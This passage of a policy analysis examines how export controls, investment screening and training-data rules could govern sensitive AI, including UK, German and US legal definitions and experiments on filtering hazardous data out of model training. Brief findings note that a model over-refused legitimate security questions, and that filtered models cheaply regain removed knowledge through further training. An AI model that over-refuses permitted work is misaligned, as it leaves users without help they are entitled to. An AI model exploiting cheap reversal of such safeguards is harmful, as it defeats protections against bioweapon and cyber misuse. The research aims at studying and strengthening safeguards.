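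For an academic project, the natural points for review are the proposal, the first working model and the publication of the weights. Reviewing projects in stages resembles JASON's advice to consider how close research is to a working product. Most projects would avoid serious delay, because a reviewer could clear a typical vision or language project at the first stage without reviewing it again. The burden would fall on the few teams that reached the last stage and then learned that they could not publish.

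Staged review is much less helpful for research on methods. A team can test its own model before releasing it, but a published algorithm may have its most important effects in a model that another company trains a year later.

### The five projects under a capability threshold

| Project | What testers could measure | Would a threshold cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A: faster attention | The algorithm's speed and cost | No: it has no abilities of its own |
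| B: vehicle re-identification | How often it matches the right vehicle | Only if someone sets a threshold for tracking |
| C: protein design | Whether its designs would work, including harmful ones | Perhaps |
| D: theorem proving | A model's skills before and after using the recipe | Depends on the model |
| E: missile target recognition | How often it identifies the right target | Only if someone sets a threshold for target recognition |

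A capability threshold, unlike a compute threshold, would not exempt Project E just because its model is small. But a proper test would need military images, and officials already know from the contract what the software is for. Project B would need its own threshold, since the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks do not cover tracking cars. Even then, its model would score the same whether a traffic office or a secret police force used it.

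The improvement is greatest for project C. Specialists could examine what the model designs and ignore how much computation went into it. They would have to rely partly on computer predictions, because making a new toxin to test it is the kind of experiment the threshold exists to prevent. They would also have to examine general-purpose language models, not only specialised tools. On a test of designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, two general-purpose models, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (the latter with its safeguards off), scored 85.1% and 82.6% respectively.

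For project D, the team could apply its recipe to a published model and test how well the resulting model can break into computers. A sharp rise in the score would be a good reason to pause before publishing, and no other criterion so far would have produced that warning. If the score barely moved, the team would have learned about only one model. The same recipe might have a much larger effect on a company's far stronger model, which the university would have no way to test.

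## Criteria based on application

An application-based criterion restricts a system because of its intended or actual use, regardless of the technique or the amount of computation. It relies on knowing what the system is for. The company in project E knows this before it trains anything, because it is working under a contract for a named missile.

In the earlier example of 10,000 projects, a rule of this kind struck the best balance between coverage and precision, but only because the example assumed that officials could find out what each project was for. Officials also have to describe the sensitive uses clearly enough for a company to tell whether the description applies to it. The British government has been trying to do that for AI since 2020.

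### Three purposes in British law

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone acquiring control of a company in one of 17 sensitive areas must first notify the government and wait for approval. A deal that closes without approval is void, and the buyer can face up to five years in prison, according to McDermott's *UK Reforms National Security and Investment Regime* (2025). The Act screens purchases rather than exports, but it raises the same drafting problem, because buyers and their lawyers have to work out from the text whether a company's AI is sensitive.

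The UK government proposed its first definition in a November 2020 consultation paper, *National Security and Investment*. The definition had two stages, one referring to "cognitive functions" and the other to "complex tasks", and neither depended on what the task was for. Many respondents objected that the risk comes from the sensitivity of the outcome, not the complexity of the task. Planning a railway timetable is complex but harmless, while a phone could match a face to a police watch list in a moment.

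Several respondents wanted AI taken off the list because it is an underlying technology, not a sector. The UK Government refused, arguing in its March 2021 reply, *National Security and Investment*, that the other areas would not cover the risks from AI. But it dropped "complex tasks" and limited the definition to three applications that it considered higher-risk.

The resulting text, *Schedule 3 Artificial intelligence*, has been in force since January 2022. It begins with a broad description of AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret the data in a way "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. A spam filter would fit. A company is covered, however, only if it researches AI, or develops or produces something that uses AI, for at least one of these purposes:

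- the identification or tracking of objects, people or events
- advanced robotics
- cyber security.

Clifford Chance's *Narrower definitions for mandatory notifications* (2021) called the scope of these applications "very broad" when the government announced them. The first, identification, is the broadest because much AI identifies something. A bank's software identifies fraudulent payments, which are events, and a fruit picker's camera identifies ripe strawberries. The law firm Kingsley Napley thought it likely that only a small subset of AI would fall clearly outside the definition.

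The other two purposes, advanced robotics and cyber security, have different problems. Advanced robotics is itself a technology, so the government had to say how advanced a robot must be. It found no recognised benchmark for sophisticated autonomy suitable for a legal text, and wrote its own descriptions with experts' help. It then excluded toys, robotic vacuum cleaners and factory robots that repeat pre-set movements. The schedule defines cyber security as the activities necessary to protect networks and their users. Read literally, that covers a program that finds flaws so that a network's owner can repair them, but not one that only breaks into networks. Ministers could still review the sale of a company that made break-in programs, because they can call in deals anywhere in the economy.

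### Which medical software identifies an event?

The BVCA (2025), which represents British private equity and venture capital firms, reported that the definition required some of its members to notify the government of deals involving AI that examines images of bone marrow or the heart, or that detects sepsis. It said officials rejected other notifications as out of scope when the AI monitored patients with dementia or Parkinson's disease.

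Each decision is defensible on the wording. Software that examines bone marrow identifies cells, and the onset of sepsis is an event. But a program that monitors a Parkinson's patient presumably tracks a person, or at least that person's tremors. None of these products has an obvious connection to national security, so the uncertainty burdens investors without protecting anyone.

The BVCA's members would benefit from a narrower law, and the BVCA chose its own examples, but official figures also suggest that notification catches mostly harmless deals. The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) reports that the government reviewed 1,220 notifications in the year to March 2026 and cleared 95.6% without further action. The government issued nine final orders, which block a deal or impose conditions.

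These figures cover all 17 areas, and they understate how many of the companies were sensitive, because officials also consider the buyer. A British pension fund, for example, could probably buy the company behind project E without difficulty. A false alarm does fairly little harm to a large company, which waits up to 30 working days for a first decision, but it does more harm to a start-up that needs the investment to pay its staff.

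### The drafts of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the government proposed a new version, which defined an AI system as a machine-based system that "can infer how to generate predictions, digital content, recommendations, decisions or other similar outputs" (Nathdwarawala, 2025, *Navigating the proposed NSIA reforms*). Nathdwarawala considered this narrower than the existing definition, but it does not look narrower, since "digital content" plainly includes a chatbot's output, which the 2021 wording covers less clearly.

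The draft was supposed to narrow coverage by no longer covering a company for using consumer AI as a tool in its internal processes. But it also added activities, including some AI testing and AI system development that improves AI's capabilities or speeds up computation.

The exclusion depended on who could buy the product, so it applied to a bakery that answered its emails with a consumer chatbot but might not apply to an accountancy firm using software sold only to accountants. In *NSI Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations 2021* (2025), ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, asked the government to consider exempting off-the-shelf products for businesses too. In *Response to the Consultation on the National Security and Investment (NSI) Regime* (2025), the law firm Irwin Mitchell called the wording "unworkable". In the firm's reading, even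 basic configuration or routine testing of an AI product could require notification, so the rules would eventually cover almost every company that used AI.

The UK government accepted much of this criticism in March 2026. Its *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) would exclude the use of AI for routine business, the use of AI licensed from others, and some routine modification and testing. The definition would apply only to companies that "create or modify" AI systems themselves. Clifford Chance's *Reforms to the UK's National Security and Investment screening regime* (2026) called this a significant improvement on both the existing definition and the July draft.

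The change still needs regulations, which the government promised to put before Parliament later in 2026. In July the Cabinet Office described this as an intention. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary published on 28 September by the defence think tank RUSI, described all the changes as subject to secondary legislation. No regulations appear to have followed by early December, so companies still have to apply the 2021 wording.

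### Back towards technology?

Creating or modifying an AI system is a role, not an application or a technique. This role distinguishes a software company from its customers, regardless of what either does with the software. A company that trains a model to predict ice cream demand and one that trains a model to find submarines both create AI systems.

The July 2025 additions are closer to a technical criterion, because a company can speed up computation or improve a model's capabilities without a particular use in mind. Project A's faster attention algorithm would fit them well. Macfarlanes' *What's caught and what's not* (2026) treats the additions as still part of the plan and describes the new focus as AI research and development.

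The government's response of March 2026 does not mention the three purposes. If the final text keeps them as a further condition, the new definition will be narrower than the old one and still based on application. If it drops them, the definition will cover nearly everyone who develops AI, much as the first draft did. The Cabinet Office's announcement in July referred to firms that "develop or modify advanced AI", and "advanced" sounds like a technical threshold that has yet to be defined. The wording published so far moves the definition at least part of the way back towards criteria based on technology.

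Excluding users also works poorly for general-purpose models. In 2021, a company that wanted AI to identify military targets usually had to train it, which made the company a developer. Now a contractor might do much of the work by prompting a language model licensed from someone else. The contractor would be the only company involved with a sensitive application, but it would not have created or modified the model.

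### Germany's list of harmful uses

German law also requires foreign investors to notify the government before they buy into certain AI companies. Since May 2021, section 55a of the Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance has covered companies that develop or make products that use AI to solve specific problems, can optimise their own algorithms, and can be used automatically to:

- carry out cyberattacks
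- imitate people in order to spread targeted disinformation
- analyse speech or identify people remotely by their bodies, for surveillance that would also be suitable for internal repression
- analyse data about people's movements, locations or communications for the same kind of surveillance.

The British purposes are ordinary activities that are occasionally harmful, whereas most of the German ones are harmful in themselves. A sepsis detector or a strawberry picker is clearly outside the German list. This entry does not cover project E's missile software either, because recognising a tank is not one of the four uses, though separate German rules cover companies that make weapons.

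The weakness of the German rule is the phrase "can be used". The rule depends on what somebody could do with a product, not on what the company intended, so it is partly a capability threshold without a score. Almost any good language model can imitate a person. The condition about optimising algorithms might exclude such a model, since the weights of most chatbots stay fixed after training, but it might not if a lawyer regards the training itself as the optimisation. The German drafters narrowed the uses much more successfully than the British did, but they kept a technical condition whose meaning depends on how engineers build their systems.

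### The American rule on outbound investment

The United States also restricts investment by Americans in some Chinese AI companies. The Treasury's rule, in force since January 2025, starts with a definition of *AI system* as broad as the British one, covering machines that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It then sorts these systems by purpose and by computation.

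| | Investment prohibited | Investment must be reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Designed only for, or intended for, military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Designed for one of those uses among others, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots |
| **Training computation** | Above 10²⁵ operations, or above 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences | Above 10²³ operations |

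Congress wrote the programme into law in the defence act for fiscal 2026. The act extends it to more countries, including Russia and Iran. It also gives the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to issue new regulations, so the exact triggers may change.

The BVCA recommended a similar approach for Britain. Combining the two criteria is attractive mainly because each covers a weakness in the other. The purpose criterion covers a small model built for a missile, which would fall far below any compute threshold, while the compute threshold covers a huge general-purpose model that has no particular purpose.

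The triggers are also alternatives, which makes them harder to evade than the geospatial software entry of 2020, where dropping one feature was enough. A company that meets k triggers has to escape all of them. If escaping trigger i alone would cost cᵢ, the total cost is at least

max(c₁, …, cₖ)

instead of the minimum.

Restricting projects that meet either criterion produces more false alarms. In the earlier example, the application rule caught 120 of 200 sensitive projects and flagged 280 harmless ones. Suppose officials add the hypothetical technical rule, which caught 60 sensitive projects and flagged 340 harmless ones. If the two rules' errors are independent, together they catch 144 sensitive projects and flag about 610 harmless ones. Coverage rises from 60% to 72%, and precision falls from 30% to 19%. That may be a good trade when the consequence is a form to fill in. The American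 rule sensibly limits its prohibition to the higher compute thresholds and the more clearly military purposes.

### Catch-all controls for AI

All three rules require a list of uses and a definition of AI. Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, writing for CSET in 2023, argued that governments should not overlook catch-all controls, which need no definition of AI because they apply to any unlisted item bound for a forbidden use. Under such a control, a company needs a licence to supply a protein model if it knows the customer wants it for a biological weapon, regardless of how the model works.

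BIS later applied this reasoning to training. In May 2025 it warned that companies might need a licence to supply advanced chips if they knew a customer would use them to train a model for weapons of mass destruction, or for military intelligence in countries such as China. Americans might also need a licence to provide other support for such training. The warning did not specify any type of model, so developers could not avoid it by changing a model's design.

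The American catch-all controls had an important gap when Weinstein and Wolf wrote. The controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons covered every item subject to the regulations, but the control on ordinary military uses in China covered only certain listed items. It did not cover most AI software, which was in the residual class, EAR99. In July 2024, BIS proposed extending that control to all items.

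A harder problem is that a company may know little about its customers. Someone who sells a custom system usually meets the buyer, asks what the system must do and tests it on the buyer's data. A company that offers a chatbot to the public does none of this. Suppose one in 10,000 of its million foreign users is working on something forbidden. The company can be practically certain that such users exist, and should expect about 100 of them. Yet the chance that any particular user is one of them is only 0.01%, far below the "high probability" that counts as knowledge. Catch-all controls therefore suit specialised systems much better than mass-market ones, unless the company monitors its users closely enough to identify suspicious ones.

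### When a model's answer is an export

It is also unclear under export law whether a general-purpose model's answer counts as an export when the same answer from a person would. Suppose the manufacturer in BIS's 400 MHz example is abroad and asks an American company's chatbot for help, and the chatbot describes technique D, one of the two that are controlled. If an American engineer had emailed the same explanation, it would have been an export of controlled technology.

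The answer depends partly on where the information came from. Published information is exempt, so a model that repeats a textbook releases nothing controlled. But a capable model can combine published facts into a procedure that nobody has published. It is hard to see why that procedure should be exempt merely because the facts were public, since an engineer's new design also draws on textbooks.

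It is also uncertain who the exporter would be. BIS advised in 2009 that a company renting out computing power does not export whatever its customers calculate with it. By analogy, the foreign manufacturer would have created the explanation of technique D by asking for it, and the chatbot company would have supplied only the computing power. The analogy is weak because customers who rent computing power must have their own expertise, whereas this manufacturer was asking the chatbot for expertise.

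Companies urgently need to know whether a model's answers count as exports, because BIS can impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export of listed technology even if the exporter did not realise what it was sending. Catch-all controls, by contrast, depend on what the exporter knows. If answers count, a company would have to check millions of them a day against the whole control list. It would also have to check the nationality of users inside the United States, since releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there can count as an export. If answers do not count, a company could lawfully provide through a chatbot what its engineers may not put in an email. A sensible compromise would be to hold the company responsible only when it knows, or deliberately avoids finding out, that its model is giving this kind of help. For listed technology, that would probably require BIS to change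 its rules.

### Models with no single application

The chatbot example also illustrates the most common objection to application-based criteria, which is that a general-purpose model has no particular intended use. Its developer can truthfully describe it as a general assistant. If an official then lists everything it could be used for, the rule again covers almost every advanced model.

One approach is to put the duties on whoever gives the model a specific use. The EU's AI Act does this for applications it classes as "high-risk", such as screening job applicants. If a company changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk, that company takes on the legal duties of a provider. The original developer has to cooperate with the company, but does not have to assume that every customer will use the system for hiring.

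Application-based criteria work well for an employer in Lyon, whom a regulator can inspect and fine. They do little about a foreign army, which is out of the regulator's reach and is the reason export controls exist. The developer's last chance to intervene is when such users run the model, and Anthropic does so with its classifiers. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, only the user knows what the application is.

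### Research with no application yet

Early research presents a different difficulty because its eventual uses may not exist yet. The British definition covers research into AI "for" one of the three purposes, so it presumably excludes a university team that only wants to understand something, such as the team behind project D. The rule therefore cannot apply until somebody has found a use for the work.

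Contracts and funders can provide some evidence sooner. They are harder to fake than a statement of purpose, since somebody has to pay. But the identity of a funder is weaker evidence than it seems, because defence departments also pay for a lot of basic science. Suppose that 2% of projects are sensitive, and that a military body funds half of the sensitive projects and 5% of the harmless ones. The probability that a militarily funded project is sensitive is then

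(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 17%.

That is more than eight times the base rate, which justifies a closer look but not a restriction. The contract's terms are more informative. A promise to deliver software for a named weapon leaves little doubt that the application is military, as do performance targets that only an armed force would want. A clause restricting publication suggests that the sponsor considers the results sensitive.

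None of this evidence exists for work that a university pays for itself and publishes. An honest answer to "What is project A for?" is "making transformers faster", and further questioning would not produce a better one.

### False and changing purposes

Buyers can also lie about the application. Someone who wants the vehicle finder for artillery has good reason to claim to be a traffic office. A technical criterion has an advantage here, because an inspector can measure a valve without having to trust anyone.

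Catch-all controls partly address this by making the seller responsible for noticing signs of military use. It is a red flag, for example, if a traffic office wants the software delivered to a barracks or complains about its accuracy on tanks. This responsibility gives honest companies a reason to ask questions, but it is less effective with companies that need the sale, as became clear in the 1990s when computers reached a Russian nuclear laboratory.

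A buyer's purpose can also change after an honest sale. A city may lend its traffic software to the army when a war starts. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, a duty that begins when it learns of the new use still has some force, because it can then stop the service. If it sold a copy of the weights, it can do little more than refuse to provide updates, and the army can keep using the model to find vehicles.

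Knowledge-based duties and technical controls may work best together. A licence requirement for the few items that are hard to replace, such as advanced chips, lets officials check a buyer before delivery. A knowledge-based duty covers the many more items that officials would never have time to check.

### The five projects under application-based criteria

To apply these rules, suppose each team forms a company. For the British and German rules, a foreign buyer wants to acquire the company. For the American rule, the company is Chinese and the investor is American.

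| Project | British definition of 2021 | German AI entry | American outbound rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: faster attention | No | No | No, unless the company also trains a large model |
| B: vehicle re-identification | Yes: tracks objects | Perhaps: could follow people's movements | Only if meant for military use, intelligence or mass surveillance |
| C: protein design | No, though the separate schedule for synthetic biology may apply | No | At least reported, because of its computation |
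| D: theorem proving | No, unless the company aims at cyber security | Perhaps, if its model can carry out attacks | Probably reported, because of its computation |
| E: missile target recognition | Yes: identifies objects | No, though the rules on weapons makers apply | Prohibited |

Project E is easy to classify under every system as a whole, though not under every system's AI entry. Its purpose is in the contract, and the company could not change it without losing its customer. This is a much better result than a compute threshold gives.

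The American results for projects C and D don't depend on purpose. The rule covers the protein model because training it takes about 10²⁴ operations. The prohibition for biological models begins at the same level, so American investors would be barred from funding a slightly larger version. The university version of project D described earlier used about 1.2 × 10²³ operations in the extra training alone, which is enough to require a report. Its developers would not know that their recipe might help a model break into computers, so officials could not learn this by asking them.

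Project B shows how much the wording of a purpose matters. The British definition covers the company because it tracks cars, whoever buys its software. The American rule covers it only if its developers intend the software for a listed use, such as mass surveillance. A catch-all control would depend on what the developers knew about the customer. The British definition is the easiest to apply, but it flags every sale to a traffic planner. A catch-all control would avoid that, but a police force that wants to follow dissidents could get the same software by not disclosing its purpose.

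## Criteria based on training data

A police force that wants to track dissidents can lie to its supplier about its purpose, but someone still has to train the software on suitable pictures. The training data may therefore reveal that purpose. *Mind the Gap* described data as the only distinctive part of military AI.

A criterion based on training data restricts a dataset, or a model trained on it, because of what the data contain. The US rule on outbound investment already does this to a limited extent by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

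### From raw data to labelled data

Brockmann's analysis for SIPRI divides the development of an AI system into four stages: setting the goals, acquiring and preparing the data, choosing the learning method, and training the model. Export law has no separate category for datasets. Brockmann thinks they could conceivably count as "technology", because the international definition includes technical data such as tables and models. Even then, a dataset would need a licence only if it was "required" for a listed item, a criterion that basic algorithms usually don't meet.

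Raw data would mostly fail the "peculiarly responsible" test too. But developers usually have to structure, label and trim their data, and these steps increasingly reflect what they want the model to do. Suppose a company has a million aerial photographs of roads. A mapmaker could use them as they are. After staff draw boxes around the vehicles, a traffic office could still use them. If staff then sort the vehicles into types of tank and add infrared images taken from a missile's angle of approach, hardly anyone except an arms maker would want the result. An official could reasonably decide that this dataset was "peculiarly responsible" for the missile's ability to tell targets apart, and classify the trained model accordingly.

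Arms makers make this easier, since many of them label their own data or commission a private dataset.

Brockmann makes an exception for methods that learn from large amounts of unlabelled data. This exception is big because it covers the main stage of training large language models. Brockmann also accepts that off-the-shelf datasets and models can end up in weapons, and that controls could not cover all of them without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. Enforcement is also difficult, because authorities may need digital forensics to detect a violation and some researchers may not realise they are exporters.

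Brockmann suggests adding control-list entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition systems, with parameters that make the related data and models easier to classify. This would fill a gap, because a dataset cannot be "required" for an item that no list mentions. But the drafters would have to distinguish the face recognition used in phones and airport gates from software that picks a face out of a crowd, and the same labelled photographs might well be used to train both.

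### Battlefield images

Military images can be scarce and easy to recognise. In August 2026 Ukraine agreed to give Britain access to Avengers AI Labs, a platform built around images from thousands of battlefield cameras and infrared sensors. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the images show tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. Ukraine's defence ministry says systems trained on them analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time.

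According to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, up to 12 British defence companies may train models on Ukraine's combat images, but the images may not leave the platform. Another country could download good neural network designs in an afternoon, but without a war of its own it would struggle to collect comparable images. Russia, which is fighting the same war, presumably has its own collection.

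Anyone who obtains a model trained on the images gets much of their military value, even if the images never leave the platform. A government that restricts the data therefore has to restrict the model's weights as well.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Controlling training data makes sense only if a model cannot easily acquire a dangerous ability without that data. Researchers have tested this by removing such data before training.

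O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they filtered out documents related to biological weapons. They listed 6,178 technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two. A strict filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. A milder filter also discarded them for most of the training, but in the final phase a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and kept those that seemed harmless.

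| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous knowledge, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge and reasoning, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on the first two tests, so the filtered models' scores on the second indicate almost no useful knowledge. Filtering hardly changed their general ability.

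In trials, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That share was probably much lower in actual use, because hazardous documents are far rarer on the web than in the trials, where they made up more than a third of the total. A developer can accept this, because discarding a harmless web page does very little damage.

The experiment tested only whether the models knew facts related to biological weapons, which is much less than being able to make one, and the models were weaker than others of their size. The models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, so a model with a search engine could recover some of what the filter had removed. Filtering also seems to work poorly against tendencies such as writing abusive text, which require no precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report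 2026* (2026) similarly describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

#### Newer experiments

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a 30-fold cut in computation. Both methods worked better on larger models. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject to medicine, and did not affect other subjects.

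Filtering training data doesn't fully determine what a model will learn, because the remaining text may still teach some of the forbidden subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) therefore also adjusted the model at regular intervals during training to make it worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. A billion-parameter model then needed about 20 times as much medical text to regain the lost knowledge as it did after filtering alone. That was still only about 2 million tokens, or roughly 15 novels' worth.

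Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to project C, described in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters, excluding viral proteins from the training data of some, and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. Without the viral data, increasing model size gave only about 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins, but 99% on other proteins. However, further training on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing time. The researchers trained only one model of each kind and did not measure the models' ability to cause harm.

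The price of undoing a filter has two parts:

cost of undoing = cost of the missing data + cost of further training

The cost of obtaining the missing data is close to zero for the protein models because most of the data are public. It could be much higher for the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Those models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on hazardous text, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this much training costs only about $50. Building the specialist datasets and tests for the experiment cost more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect getting good data to be the main obstacle to undoing a filter. If so, filtering gives lasting protection only when the missing data are hard to get, which is a good argument for controlling access to the data.

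### Grading biological data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five "Biosecurity Data Levels". Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Levels 1 to 4 cover virus data, graded by how much the data is likely to help a model learn what makes a virus dangerous.

The controls become stricter with each level. At level 1, data holders would log who used the data and watch for unusual downloads. Users would have to prove their identity at level 2, get approval for their intended use at level 3, and pass screening in advance at level 4. At the top two levels, they would work inside a secure computing facility, bringing their code to the data and taking out only results that had passed a check. The facility would not release the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers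 already use such facilities for patient records, though not for large-scale AI training.

The restrictions would apply only to newly created data, and the government would lift them for any pathogen causing a major outbreak. An independent board would write the detailed rules, which would bind private companies as well as publicly funded laboratories. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them.

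Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. A companion article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), describes their endorsement more modestly, as a plea to prevent certain uses of AI. Someone could support that aim without endorsing these five levels.

The exception for outbreaks may only partly answer the objection that access controls would slow urgent research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a generally sympathetic commentary, raises the concern that the levels might have delayed research in early 2020. An exception helps only after officials have recognised the outbreak, and scientists may need to share data to recognise it.

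The definitions also need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing research rules for asking scientists whether an outcome is "reasonably anticipated", but use the same phrase to define their own levels. They expect the board to replace it with objective descriptions, such as named families of viruses and amounts of data. The board would then face the usual difficulty of writing a technical list, although in a much smaller field than AI.

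More fundamentally, the restricted data may not be necessary. The top levels mostly protect measurements of how viruses behave, but some models already make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone. If larger models can predict the rest this way, the levels will need revision. The protein experiment is mildly reassuring because its models depended on data from a particular family of viruses and did not readily generalise from other families. Maiwald also co-wrote the proposal, so the two works are not fully independent.

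### Code and mathematics

In computer security, a model can pick up hacking skills from ordinary programming, as Mythos Preview apparently did, so the data useful for hacking are neither scarce nor easy to recognise. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which tested a way of marking hazardous sentences in training data instead of deleting them, found that harmless and hazardous knowledge are closer together in security than in biology. The experimenters had to add harmless security texts to stop the model from refusing too many legitimate questions.

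Developers who filter such data must either leave in some dangerous material or remove material that is useful for general ability. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) considers this trade-off inevitable. In programming, the useful material is also commercially valuable, as an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a possible solution. The team built models with a separate module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. During training, texts on a subject always changed that subject's module and only sometimes changed the shared part of the model. The operator could then switch a module off for users without permission to use it. At sizes up to 5 billion parameters, a model with a module switched off performed much like one that had never been trained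 on that subject's data. A company could therefore offer several levels of access without training several models.

But the cybersecurity texts were academic papers, and ordinary code stayed in the shared part. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they could break into a computer. Switching off the module made a model worse at predicting security papers, but it may have had little effect on the programming skills an attacker needs.

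Training data for mathematics is even harder to restrict. The background knowledge is in textbooks, and in project D the model generates its own training data by attempting proofs. An official could not restrict that dataset in advance because it would not yet exist, and once it existed, it would consist of correct proofs.

### The five projects under a data criterion

| Project | What it learns from | Would a data criterion cover it? |
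|---|---|---|
| A: faster attention | Any text, for testing | No |
| B: vehicle re-identification | Public traffic images | No |
| C: protein design | Public databases of protein sequences | Not as it stands |
| D: theorem proving | Proofs the model writes itself | No |
| E: missile target recognition | Military images of targets | Yes |

Project E is again the easiest to identify. This time the evidence would remain even if the company hid its contract, because the company could not easily train the software without pictures of targets.

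Training data are much less informative about project B. A secret police force could train the tracking system on public traffic images and only later use it to track dissidents, so nothing in the training set would reveal its purpose.

The proposed biosecurity levels would leave project C's existing data open. Its developers could choose to filter out the riskiest sequences, but if they published the weights, anyone could put the missing knowledge back cheaply. But if the team later wanted to improve its model with new measurements from level 3 or 4, it would have to train inside a secure facility and might have to leave the finished weights there.
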